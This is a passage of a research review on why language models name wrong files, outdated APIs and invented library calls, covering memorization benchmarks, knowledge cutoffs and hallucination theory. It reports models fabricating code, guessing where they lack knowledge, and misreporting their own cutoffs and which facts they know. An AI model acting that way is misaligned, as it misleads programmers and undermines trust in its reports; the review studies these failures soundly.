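
There appears to be no published measurement of how often models name the right file in an obscure repository they cannot see. The closest questions are in *AgentLTL* (2026), where the task is to give the exact path of the file that defines a given function or class. Its 160 questions cover 16 Python repositories, eight of them niche or recent, but it is designed for agents with tools, so it does not test guessing from memory. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) covers 26 lesser-known repositories, but its questions are about the code in general.

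Choosing recent repositories does not fully rule out familiarity. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked for signs of memorization in 580 repositories newer than the reported cutoffs of three models. It flagged between 68 and 82 of them, depending on the model, when chance would account for about 29. New projects often reuse older code and structure, so a model can "remember" parts of a repository created after it was trained. For such projects, memory and convention are hard to tell apart even in principle.

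The drop in performance from famous to less famous projects suggests that models would do worse on a library like Pellwire than on NumPy or pandas. The size of the gap would depend on how closely the library follows convention.

### Familiar projects under new names

Another way to test for memory is to take a famous project and change its names. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a system called SchrodingerRepo that disguises SWE-bench projects in four ways:

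- It rewords the issue.
- It renames the project's files, folders, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.
- It changes the order of functions and classes inside files.
- It rewrites code near the fault without changing what the code does.

The new names are consistent throughout the project, and the system translates them back whenever the agent runs a command, so the task stays the same. Unlike the models in the earlier tests, these agents could search and read the files.

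With all four changes, the share of Verified issues that the agents solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, went from 46.8% to 35.6%. The largest drop, for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, comes from 300 issues that the researchers selected for showing the strongest signs of memorization, so it probably overstates the effect on the full set. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while no other single change lowered them by more than 3.4.

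The agents also took more actions. In the two models with a reported breakdown, 82% and 84% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository, and few went into editing or testing. In one Django example, an agent working with the original names soon searched `django/db/models/` and found the faulty file. Under the new names, that file was at `storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`, and the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same fix.

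The disguise might simply make projects harder to understand, since `Ledger` is a less helpful name than `Query` for code that queries a database. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise, and needed only 8% more actions with it, compared with 76% more on Verified. This suggests that the loss on Verified came at least partly from lost familiarity. But a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five issues, so the check could easily have missed a real effect on success.

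### When the name outweighs the code

Names can strongly influence a model's choice even when some of the code is in its context. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (Chen, Lao and colleagues, 2026) studied rerankers, models that score candidate files and put the most likely one first. The experiments show how much a plausible name affects a file's ranking, although a reranker cannot invent a path because every candidate is a real file.

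The researchers trained two versions of the model Qwen2.5-14B. They gave one version each file's path and up to 50 lines from the start of the file, and gave the other only the path. On 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, accuracy was almost the same, at 57.0% with code and 55.7% without. The researchers then replaced the paths with meaningless ones, so that `cirq/value/linear_dict.py` became `d_f4e8/d_a406/m_008e.py`. Accuracy fell to 39.7% with code and 0.3% without. The version given code had learned to use it, but this had made almost no difference when the paths were informative.

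In another experiment, the researchers took issues for which the reranker had chosen the right file and swapped that file's path with another candidate's, leaving the code in place. The reranker then switched to the wrong file in 63% of cases when the other candidate was chosen at random, and in 80% when it came from the same folder. It followed the path even though the code it had ranked first was still in its context. However, the opening lines of a file often contain little more than imports and comments, so the code may have been weak evidence. Training on examples with shuffled paths made the model much less likely to switch.

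Chen, Lao and colleagues also tested systems that could search a repository and open whole files. The table shows how many of 193 issues each system got right on its first choice.

| System | Model | Original paths | Meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and reading tools | gpt-6.1-sol | 188 | 188 |
| Search and reading tools | GPT-4.1-mini | 142 | 92 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

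Agentless narrows down the folders by name before it reads any code, which explains why it failed completely. The result for gpt-6.1-sol shows that a strong model does not need informative paths if it can read the files, but not how well it would guess if it couldn't read them.

### Is it reasonable to guess by convention?

A programmer who joins a new project also looks for retry code in a file called `retry.py`, and often finds it there. Chen, Lao and colleagues call informative paths "legitimate evidence" because developers name files after what the code does. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluating Name-Only Directory Routing for One-Shot Code Search*, tested this on 82 issues from 11 repositories. A model that saw only folder and file names found 46.5% of the relevant files within eight tries, compared with 35.2% for a keyword search of the code. Outdated names also do less harm than the artificial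 swaps. When Chen, Lao and colleagues showed the reranker renamed files under their earliest recorded paths, its accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

These results support using convention to choose from a list of existing files, where even a wrong choice is a real file. Producing a path without a list is harder. The Claude models that Prathifkumar and colleagues tested without a list named no correct file for more than 60% of the SWE-rebench issues, even though they could make several guesses.

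The questions programmers ask a model may also be harder than average. Someone looking for Pellwire's retry delay will probably try `src/retry.py` first and ask a model only if that file does not exist. Convention is least useful for such questions, although no study seems to have measured how common they are.

A wrong path is often easy to discover, because the programmer tries to open the file and can't find it. It can cause more trouble when the programmer is adding code. Someone who creates `src/retry.py` and sets a new delay in it may see no error, because Pellwire never loads that file and will keep using the old delay.

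Convention can therefore justify suggesting `src/retry.py` as a place to look, but not stating that the delay is there. A model could say that it has not seen the repository and that a file with a name like `retry.py` is a sensible first place to check. The programmer would get the same lead and a reason to verify it before writing any code.

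## Knowledge cutoffs: projects that are new or have changed

Software projects change after a model's knowledge cutoff, and new ones appear. How much of this a model misses depends on its actual cutoff, which is less certain than the published date suggests.

### Stated cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the date its maker gives for the end of its training data. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a marketing blog's comparison of the makers' documentation, lists the cutoffs as of June 2026. OpenAI gave December 2025 for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Anthropic gave January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, released in June. Google gave January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, 16 months after its cutoff. The training data becomes more out of date the longer a model stays in use.

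A newer model does not always have newer training data. Google gives a January 2025 cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini 3.5 Flash is 14 months newer. A library from mid-2025 would be missing from both models' training data.

A model's stated knowledge cutoff is approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it, and that only the model's release date is a firm upper bound. Knowledge can also be sparser before the stated cutoff. For each model, Anthropic publishes both the date its training data ends and a "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these dates are July 2025 and February 2025.

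### Effective cutoffs

A single cutoff date also hides differences between subjects. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well several open models predicted the text of each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was the month whose versions it predicted best.

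For some models, the effective knowledge cutoff is years earlier than the date of their newest training data. The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting versions of Wikipedia pages from mid-2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched the training data, they found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia pages were versions from before 2023.

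Training data can contain more copies of a page's old versions than of its newest one, for two reasons. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a snapshot from 2023 still contains copies of Wikipedia pages as they stood in 2016. Developers also try to remove duplicates before training, but their tools miss many copies that differ only slightly, and old versions have had years longer than the newest to be copied across the web.

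The number of copies can matter more than the date of the latest one. The Pile, an older training dataset, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff of March 2020. A model trained on the Pile without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff. The problem also seems limited to text that people revise. New York Times articles mostly stay as published, and their effective cutoffs matched the end of the training data.

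Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the Wikipedia method to models including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, whose training data both run to December 2023. The best matches were versions from May 2019 and September 2018. The paper counts these results as errors in estimating the cutoff, but they would also be expected if the training data still contains more old Wikipedia text than new.

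Software is revised over time, like a Wikipedia article. Tutorials, forum answers and copied repositories still show version 1 of a library long after version 2 is released, and new code often uses old versions too. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 files in which public Python projects list the libraries they need, and many of the projects specified an exact version well behind the latest release. A model's effective cutoff for Pellwire could therefore be version 1, even if its training data also included version 2.

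Llama 3.3 70B has a stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023, but two tests found that its accuracy fell before then. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested it on news events and found that its accuracy dropped in February and September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on US economic figures, such as monthly inflation and share prices, and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. The different kinds of questions may account for some of the difference between the two results.

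### The last months before a cutoff

A library can be older than a model's cutoff and still be almost absent from the model's training data. Most of what people write about a new library appears in the years after its release, as users publish tutorials, ask questions and copy its code into their own projects. If the model's developers collect training data a month after the release, they may find only an announcement and the first documentation.

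A model's accuracy tends to decline gradually as the material gets more recent. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a steady decline of this kind for clinical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

Cipollone and colleagues found a similar gradual decline for software. Among models whose cutoffs fell within the period covered, accuracy on functions that had changed between versions fell by 4.8 percentage points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Accuracy on unchanged functions from the same releases stayed level. The researchers conclude that accuracy depends on how much code using a given version existed at the time of training.

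A case from the programming language Rust fits this explanation. Rust's developers made the function `first_chunk_mut` officially available in March 2024. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a cutoff of April 2024, a task suited to that function. The model used an older, less safe method, but it used the new function correctly once the researchers had described it. The function came out only about a month before the cutoff, so the model may have seen very little code that used it. *RustEvo²* instead blames old habits in the training data and says the function came out "well before" the cutoff.

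### What models report about their own cutoffs

Training adjusts a model's weights only in response to existing text, so a release that nobody has written about yet has no effect on the weights, and nothing in them marks it as missing. If a programmer asks about such a release, say Pellwire 3, the model computes the next token just as it would for version 1.

A model cannot learn its own cutoff date from web pages written before it existed. Its developer can supply the date in post-training or in the instructions that an application places before each conversation. Otherwise the model predicts a plausible date, just as it predicts a plausible package name.

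Pęzik and colleagues compared models' stated cutoffs with the dates the models gave when asked and with dates measured by a test. The test had 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 that nobody could reliably have predicted. The researchers looked for points where a model's accuracy dropped and recorded how often it declined to answer. The table shows six of the models they tested.

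| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in accuracy | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
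| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Only GPT-4o gave its stated cutoff date, and the other models all gave earlier dates than their stated ones. gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, which was almost three years too early, and Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes gave the same date. That is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The two models may have learned the date from ChatGPT conversations that people posted online, though the study did not test this.

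Some models have two drops, and in at least 11 of them, from nine companies, the earlier drop falls in the second half of February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops were trained in stages with different cutoffs. That seems doubtful for the earlier drop, because so many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same fortnight. A simpler explanation would be that the questions get harder after that date, or that the companies share a gap in their web data.

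Models also misreport which individual facts they know. Qian and colleagues had models choose a value for each of 2,226 dated economic facts, then choose again and label the answer as known or guessed. GPT-5 chose correctly on 76% of the scored facts, compared with about 27% by chance, but labelled only 38% of the full set as known. It was right on 61% of the facts it labelled as guesses. Some of this caution may be reasonable, because picking one of four values is easier than recalling a number. Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite mistake and kept labelling facts as known up to early 2023, more than a year past the point where its accuracy had fallen to chance.

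van Adrichem and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the misreported dates. They measured a model's sense of the current year in two ways. In one test, the model continued a phrase such as "In 2021 there", and the researchers noted the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. In 13 base models, this year was within about 10 months of the end of the training data on average. In the other test, they simply had the model state the current year. They followed this second answer through the training of two OLMo 2 models, whose data end in 2023. During pretraining, the answers varied and averaged between 2011 and 2016. After the first stage of post-training, both models always answered 2023.

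The weights therefore contain a rough trace of when the data end, because text about past years uses different verbs from text about future ones. But a model's direct answer about the date comes from post-training. When the researchers wrote a different year into the prompt, the stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, while the year implied by the verbs changed in only 1.7%. An application that supplies today's date may get a model to state the right year without making it treat what it learned in training as old. The trace also covers the data as a whole, so it does not show whether Pellwire has changed.

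### A stale answer and a fabrication

A changed library and a new library lead to different errors. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example of a changed one. They asked GPT-4o mini for a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are distributed, using version 0.13.0 of the Python library seaborn. The model had to set the amount of smoothing to 1.5, and wrote:

```python
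sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

The option `bw` was correct in earlier versions. In version 0.13.0, seaborn's developers deprecated it in favor of two new options, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, so the current code would be:

```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The first line is a stale answer, so a programmer who looks up `bw` can find out what replaced it.

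For a new library, suppose that Pellwire came out after the model's cutoff. Its real code loads a module called `pwire` and sets the retry delay through a policy:

```python
import pwire
client = pwire.connect(policy=pwire.Policy(wait=5))
```

A model that has learned nothing about Pellwire might write:

```python
from pellwire import Client
client = Client(max_retries=3, retry_delay=5)
```

This is a fabrication. Many libraries have a `Client` with options like these, but Pellwire never did, so the programmer can't use release notes to trace the invented names to the real ones.

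*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for general facts, calling the two errors "stale recall" and "confabulation". Of the six models tested, Llama 2 had the earliest cutoff and made the most errors of both kinds, partly because more of the questions fell after its cutoff.

Some outdated code produces no error. Claude's older method in the Rust example still works, so a programmer may never learn of the newer function. Developers can also change what a function does while keeping its name and inputs, so the old call runs but gives a different result. Even when given a description of the function, models in the tests by Liang, Gong and colleagues solved only 38.0% of tasks involving such changes, compared with 65.8% of tasks involving newly available functions.

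### Tests on old and new versions

Researchers have been measuring outdated code from AI models for several years. Ashik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that 25% to 38% of the API calls models suggested for eight Python libraries were deprecated. More recent benchmarks run the generated code or check it against a record of each library version.

*RustEvo²* compares how models handle software changes from before and after their cutoffs. Liang, Gong and colleagues tested five models with cutoffs between October 2023 and July 2024. They used 204 tasks based on changes to Rust and its popular packages from July to October 2023, and 220 based on changes from September 2024 to January 2025. Without any description of the changes, the models solved an average of 56.1% of the earlier tasks and 32.5% of the later ones. o1-mini dropped the most, from 61.8% to 30.5%.

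The cutoff may not explain the whole 23.6-point difference. When the researchers described the relevant function in the prompt, the averages rose to 70.9% and 41.4%, widening the gap to 29.5 points. If missing knowledge were the only problem, the description should have narrowed the gap. Liang, Gong and colleagues suggest that models make better use of a description when they have already learned the function. The later tasks could also be harder. Even with no description, the models solved about a third of the later tasks, probably because a function's purpose is often clear from its name or from similar functions.

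*GitChameleon 2.0* tests whether models can choose between library versions they should already have learned. It contains 328 problems based on documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each problem specifies a version, and Misra and colleagues ran the models' code with that version installed. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, before the cutoffs of most models tested. Even so, the largest commercial models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved only 48% to 51% of the problems. The best result was 55.2%, for Gemini 3 Flash.

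Those failures include ordinary bugs, which can't be separated out because the benchmark has no matching problems about functions that never changed. General programming ability does not seem to be the main factor. The models' scores were only weakly related to their scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test (rank correlation of 0.21), although this figure is imprecise because it comes from only about a dozen models. Many of the errors were easy to repair. When GPT-4.1 mini was given a test result and could revise its code, its success rate rose from 44% to 68%.

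*LibEvoBench* provides the missing comparison by scoring functions that stayed the same separately from those that developers had added, removed or altered. Cipollone and colleagues tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its description and list its parameters from memory. The table gives average scores for the best model from each company.

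| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have stated cutoffs of August 2025, which is later than every version in the test. They still did worse on changed functions, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. A model may therefore not have learned a change well even if the change came before its cutoff.

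Adding the required version to the prompt did little to help three models complete PyTorch code. The effect on accuracy for changed functions ranged from −0.1 to 1.6 points, and from 1.7 to 2.8 points with extra reasoning before the answer. A model cannot work out by reasoning that a developer renamed an option. Reasoning raised scores overall, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap between unchanged and changed functions still grew from 4.7 points in the oldest PyTorch release to 10.9 in the newest.

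For functions whose parameters had changed, roughly 6% to 14% of the parameters that models listed from memory belonged to a different version. These errors, like invented parameters, were much less common in working calls.

All three benchmarks rely mainly on popular libraries. When a library with few users changes, much less new code appears for a model to learn from, so results for a project like Pellwire would probably be worse.

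### Why a cutoff does not explain the guess

A knowledge cutoff explains why a model cannot name Pellwire's new file, but not why it names a different file. The model could instead reply that its information may be out of date, which requires no knowledge of Pellwire.

Pęzik and colleagues recorded large differences in how often models declined to answer. Every prompt told the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. After the last drop in accuracy, where both models had reached the end of what they had learned, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions and Google's Gemma 3 4B declined 13%. Gemma 3 27B, a larger model with the same stated cutoff as the 4B version, declined 46%.

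Later training can also change how often a model declines to answer. Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 answers about events in 2025, all wrong, and refused nearly all the other questions. Other developers then trained a new version of that model further. It earned full or partial marks on 47 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and scored zero on the other 81%, so it must have attempted at least 47.

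Models probably decline to answer less often when the question is about software. Many of the news questions include a date, such as January 17, 2023, which a model can compare with whatever it has learned about its cutoff. A programmer who asks where Pellwire sets its retry delay gives no date, and nothing in the question suggests the answer may have changed.

Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool, but no such warning, for 16,444 PyTorch tasks that each specified the required version. The model never searched, even though it had plenty of room to improve. Without the tool or extra reasoning, it had chosen the right function in about 77% of the tasks that involved changed functions. The instruction to output only the missing code may have discouraged it from using the tool.

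## Rare facts: why being in the training data is not enough

Even if Pellwire had been public for years before a model's knowledge cutoff, the model might still answer `pip install pellwire` instead of the real command, `pip install pwire-http`. The model's developers may not have collected the one web page that gives the real command. If they did, that single page may have changed the weights too little for the model to learn the command, or the model may have learned it but fail to produce it when asked.

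Kalai and colleagues published a mathematical account of such errors as a preprint in September 2025 and in Nature in April 2026. It mainly concerns facts that are missing from the training data. Other researchers have studied a separate question, how well models learn facts that are in the data, by counting how often a fact appears.

### Generating answers and classifying them

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements. Real training text contains many, but the assumption rules out the simplest explanation, that models only repeat other people's mistakes. They also allow the text to contain any number of "I don't know" answers.

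The proof also assumes that the base model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities roughly match the text it learned from. It needs only a weak form of this. If we divide all possible texts into those the model gives a high probability and those it gives a low one, the high-probability group should make up about the same share of the model's output as of the training text. The difference between the two shares is δ. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because if the shares differed, scaling one group's probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

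The central step is to compare two tasks: generating a valid answer, and classifying a given answer as valid or not. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 then says:

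G ≥ 2C − |V|/|E| − δ

G is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, C is the share of test items it misclassifies, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. There are usually far more erroneous texts than valid ones, so |V|/|E| is small. A calibrated base model must therefore generate errors at a rate at least about twice its misclassification rate.

The model accepts an error as valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates an accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The model can also reject valid texts that are common in the training data, by giving them too little probability. If the model is calibrated, its low-probability texts make up the same share of its output as of the training data. The valid texts among them are too few and too improbable to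 make up that share, so errors make up the rest.

Theorem 1 applies to any language model, but it matters only when valid texts are hard to tell from errors. For a learnable pattern such as spelling, C can be close to zero.

### What singletons measure

A fact is hard to learn when no pattern predicts it. In the simplified setting of Theorem 3, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Birthdays come close to this. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, no training method can recover it. The proof uses this by treating the missing answers as if they were chosen after training.

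The error rate then depends on how often questions concern missing facts. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but the number of facts that appear exactly once, called singletons, gives an estimate. This method is called Good–Turing estimation, after Alan Turing, who had the idea, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list. If we pick one of the 1,000 at random, there is a 20% chance that its species is new compared with the other 999. The next bird the birdwatcher sees should therefore have about a 20% chance of being a new species.

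For training data, the singleton rate s is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Theorem 3 says that, with a probability of at least 99%:

G ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N accounts for the randomness in which facts reached the training data.

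Suppose the training data consist of 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are singletons, so s is 0.2. The term 2/m is about 0.005 and the sampling term is about 0.015. Then G ≥ 0.18 − δ, so a perfectly calibrated base model would give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time in this example, so the bound could not be much higher.

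With only 5,000 statements, the sampling term would be about 1.2, which would push the bound below zero and make it useless. The term drops to 0.2 only at around 300,000 statements. The theorem is therefore useful for a large body of facts, such as the install commands of all Python packages, but not for the few pages about one library.

The singleton bound concerns facts that are missing from the training data, not facts that models saw once and forgot. The model in the proof of the 20.1% figure has memorized every fact in its training data perfectly and errs only on questions that the data don't answer. If Pellwire's install command is a singleton, then under the theorem it is a sign that many similar libraries are missing from the data altogether, not that a model will get that command wrong.

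The same imaginary model shows why a base model guesses about missing facts. It answers a question with "I don't know" as often as that answer follows the question in the training text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Programmers seldom write "I don't know" after `pip install`, so the model seldom will either.

### Experiments and criticism

The theorem extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or "I don't know" answers. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that earlier version. They trained very simple models, which generate each item in a statement based only on the item before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As they raised the share of singletons from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly in a straight line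 from about 0% to about 50%. Because calibration also worsened, this result is compatible with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns also trained two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both older language models, on 10,000 made-up biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. The results on calibration were less consistent. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made the smaller T5 model less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by about 40%, as the theory allows. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants. They hallucinated less, by 8% to 10%, only when the examples were repeated at the start.

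Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely confirming the relationship. The experiments do support the link between singletons and errors, but they used models far smaller than current ones, and the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers of the paper reporting the experiments.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question the role of calibration. They use the earlier version of the theory to show that a model that makes any statements outside its training data will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps making new statements. This fits software well, because naming a file in a project the model has never seen is a new statement. But their proof keeps the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is clearly wrong for software.

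### Why some guesses about software are right

The install name of a Python library is easier to predict than a birthday, which could be any day of the year, because it is usually the project's name or something close to it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) adapt the theory to such partly predictable facts in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They study scientific discovery, which also requires a model to state something true that was not in its training data. Under the theory's original assumptions, a model would almost never do this.

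Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a group of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle as true or false. If the candidates a model produces have an average probability γ of being true, it makes on average γ/(1 − γ) correct guesses for every wrong one, or one discovery per hallucination at γ = 0.5. In their experiments, models trained on data with more singletons also made more correct predictions of new materials and DNA changes. A high singleton rate can therefore accompany more correct guesses as well as more wrong ones.

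Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the libraries missing from the training data install under their project name. A model that always guessed the project name would be wrong about one in five of these libraries. If 20% of questions concerned them, it would be wrong on only 4% of all questions, rather than 20%.

A calibrated model that picks its answers at random according to their probabilities would do worse. It would give the project name 80% of the time, and that name would be correct 80% of the time, so it would be right on about 64% of the missing libraries and wrong on about 7% of all questions.

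A model that always follows convention is wrong only about libraries that break convention, such as Pellwire. The same habit produces its right and wrong answers, so a developer could not remove the habit without losing the correct guesses.

### From base models to assistants

The singleton bound applies to calibrated base models, but programmers mostly use assistants. When a model is badly calibrated, δ is large and the bound no longer implies that the model must make errors. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is badly calibrated but never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense, and OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The theorem explains why pretraining leaves errors for post-training to remove, but not why some remain afterwards.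 Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors largely on tests that reward guessing.

In a small test called *MonperrusBench*, the software engineering researcher Monperrus (2026) asked roughly 30 models for his own biography and checked the answers himself. Five models each invented a different name for his research group, such as "Automated Software Engineering Laboratory" or "AI for Software Engineering", and all five names would suit a group in his field. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3 Pro made four errors, while the older GPT-4o mini made none. Each model answered only once, and a short answer has fewer chances to be wrong, so the error counts are a poor basis for ranking the models. But the test shows that an assistant can describe a little-known subject without inventing details.

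### Facts that appear many times

Kalai and Vempala concluded that pretraining gives models no statistical reason to invent references to books and articles, because most publications appear in the data more than once. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, one that cannot represent the facts well even when the data contain them. They point out that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

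Their clearest example is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" from the words "out of" alone. If half of these sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

Current models can look much further back than two words, so the example does not explain why they get references wrong. A simpler explanation may be that a model needs to see a fact far more than twice to learn it, while only singletons, the facts that appear exactly once, raise the bound. An article that ten web pages mention could then be too rare for the model to learn, even though it does not raise the bound.

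In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained models with about 40 million parameters on the result. Each person's biography appeared between 1 and 256 times, in varying words. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Their recall rose from 20% at about 10 appearances to 80% at about 100.

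Developers could easily overlook such gaps because rare facts make up so little of the text that they hardly affect the average loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. Lu and Zhang also trained models with less precise arithmetic, which saves computing power. These models needed a fact to appear about 1.5 times as often to learn it, but their loss was only about 2% worse.

Other experiments give higher numbers. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tested models with 360 million parameters on invented facts, using multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so appearances of a fact and leveled off near 1,000.

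In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on Wikipedia and tested them on real facts. The models chose the right answer for 26% to 33% of facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and for 79% to 89% of more frequent ones. The count includes every sentence that mentions both parts of a fact, such as an aircraft and its maker, even if the sentence does not say how they are related. A model may therefore have seen the fact itself much less often than the count indicates.

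All these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones probably need fewer appearances of a fact to learn it. In the tests by Christoph and colleagues, larger models did better on rare facts, but size made no consistent difference on common ones. The exact thresholds should not be applied to a current assistant, but one page about Pellwire would be far below all of them.

An older study of larger models found the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a trivia question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

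People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions from the training data and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the original model had already got wrong. This is good evidence that models do worse on rare facts because fewer training documents cover them.

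Collecting more web text may help less than expected. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets and found that facts rare in one tended to be rare in the others. They also estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts through size alone. They got this figure by extending a trend from one family of older models far beyond the data, so it is better evidence of how slowly those models improved with size than of how large current models need to be.

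### Common and rare API calls

For software, the most direct evidence on frequency comes from *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task gives the model the start of a program and a comment describing the next step, and the model has to write the API call that performs it. A call counts as valid if it uses the right function with inputs that the function accepts. Jain and colleagues measured how common each function is by counting its appearances in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. The table shows the share of valid calls for five of the 12 models tested.

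| Model | More than 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 79% | 23% | 5% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |

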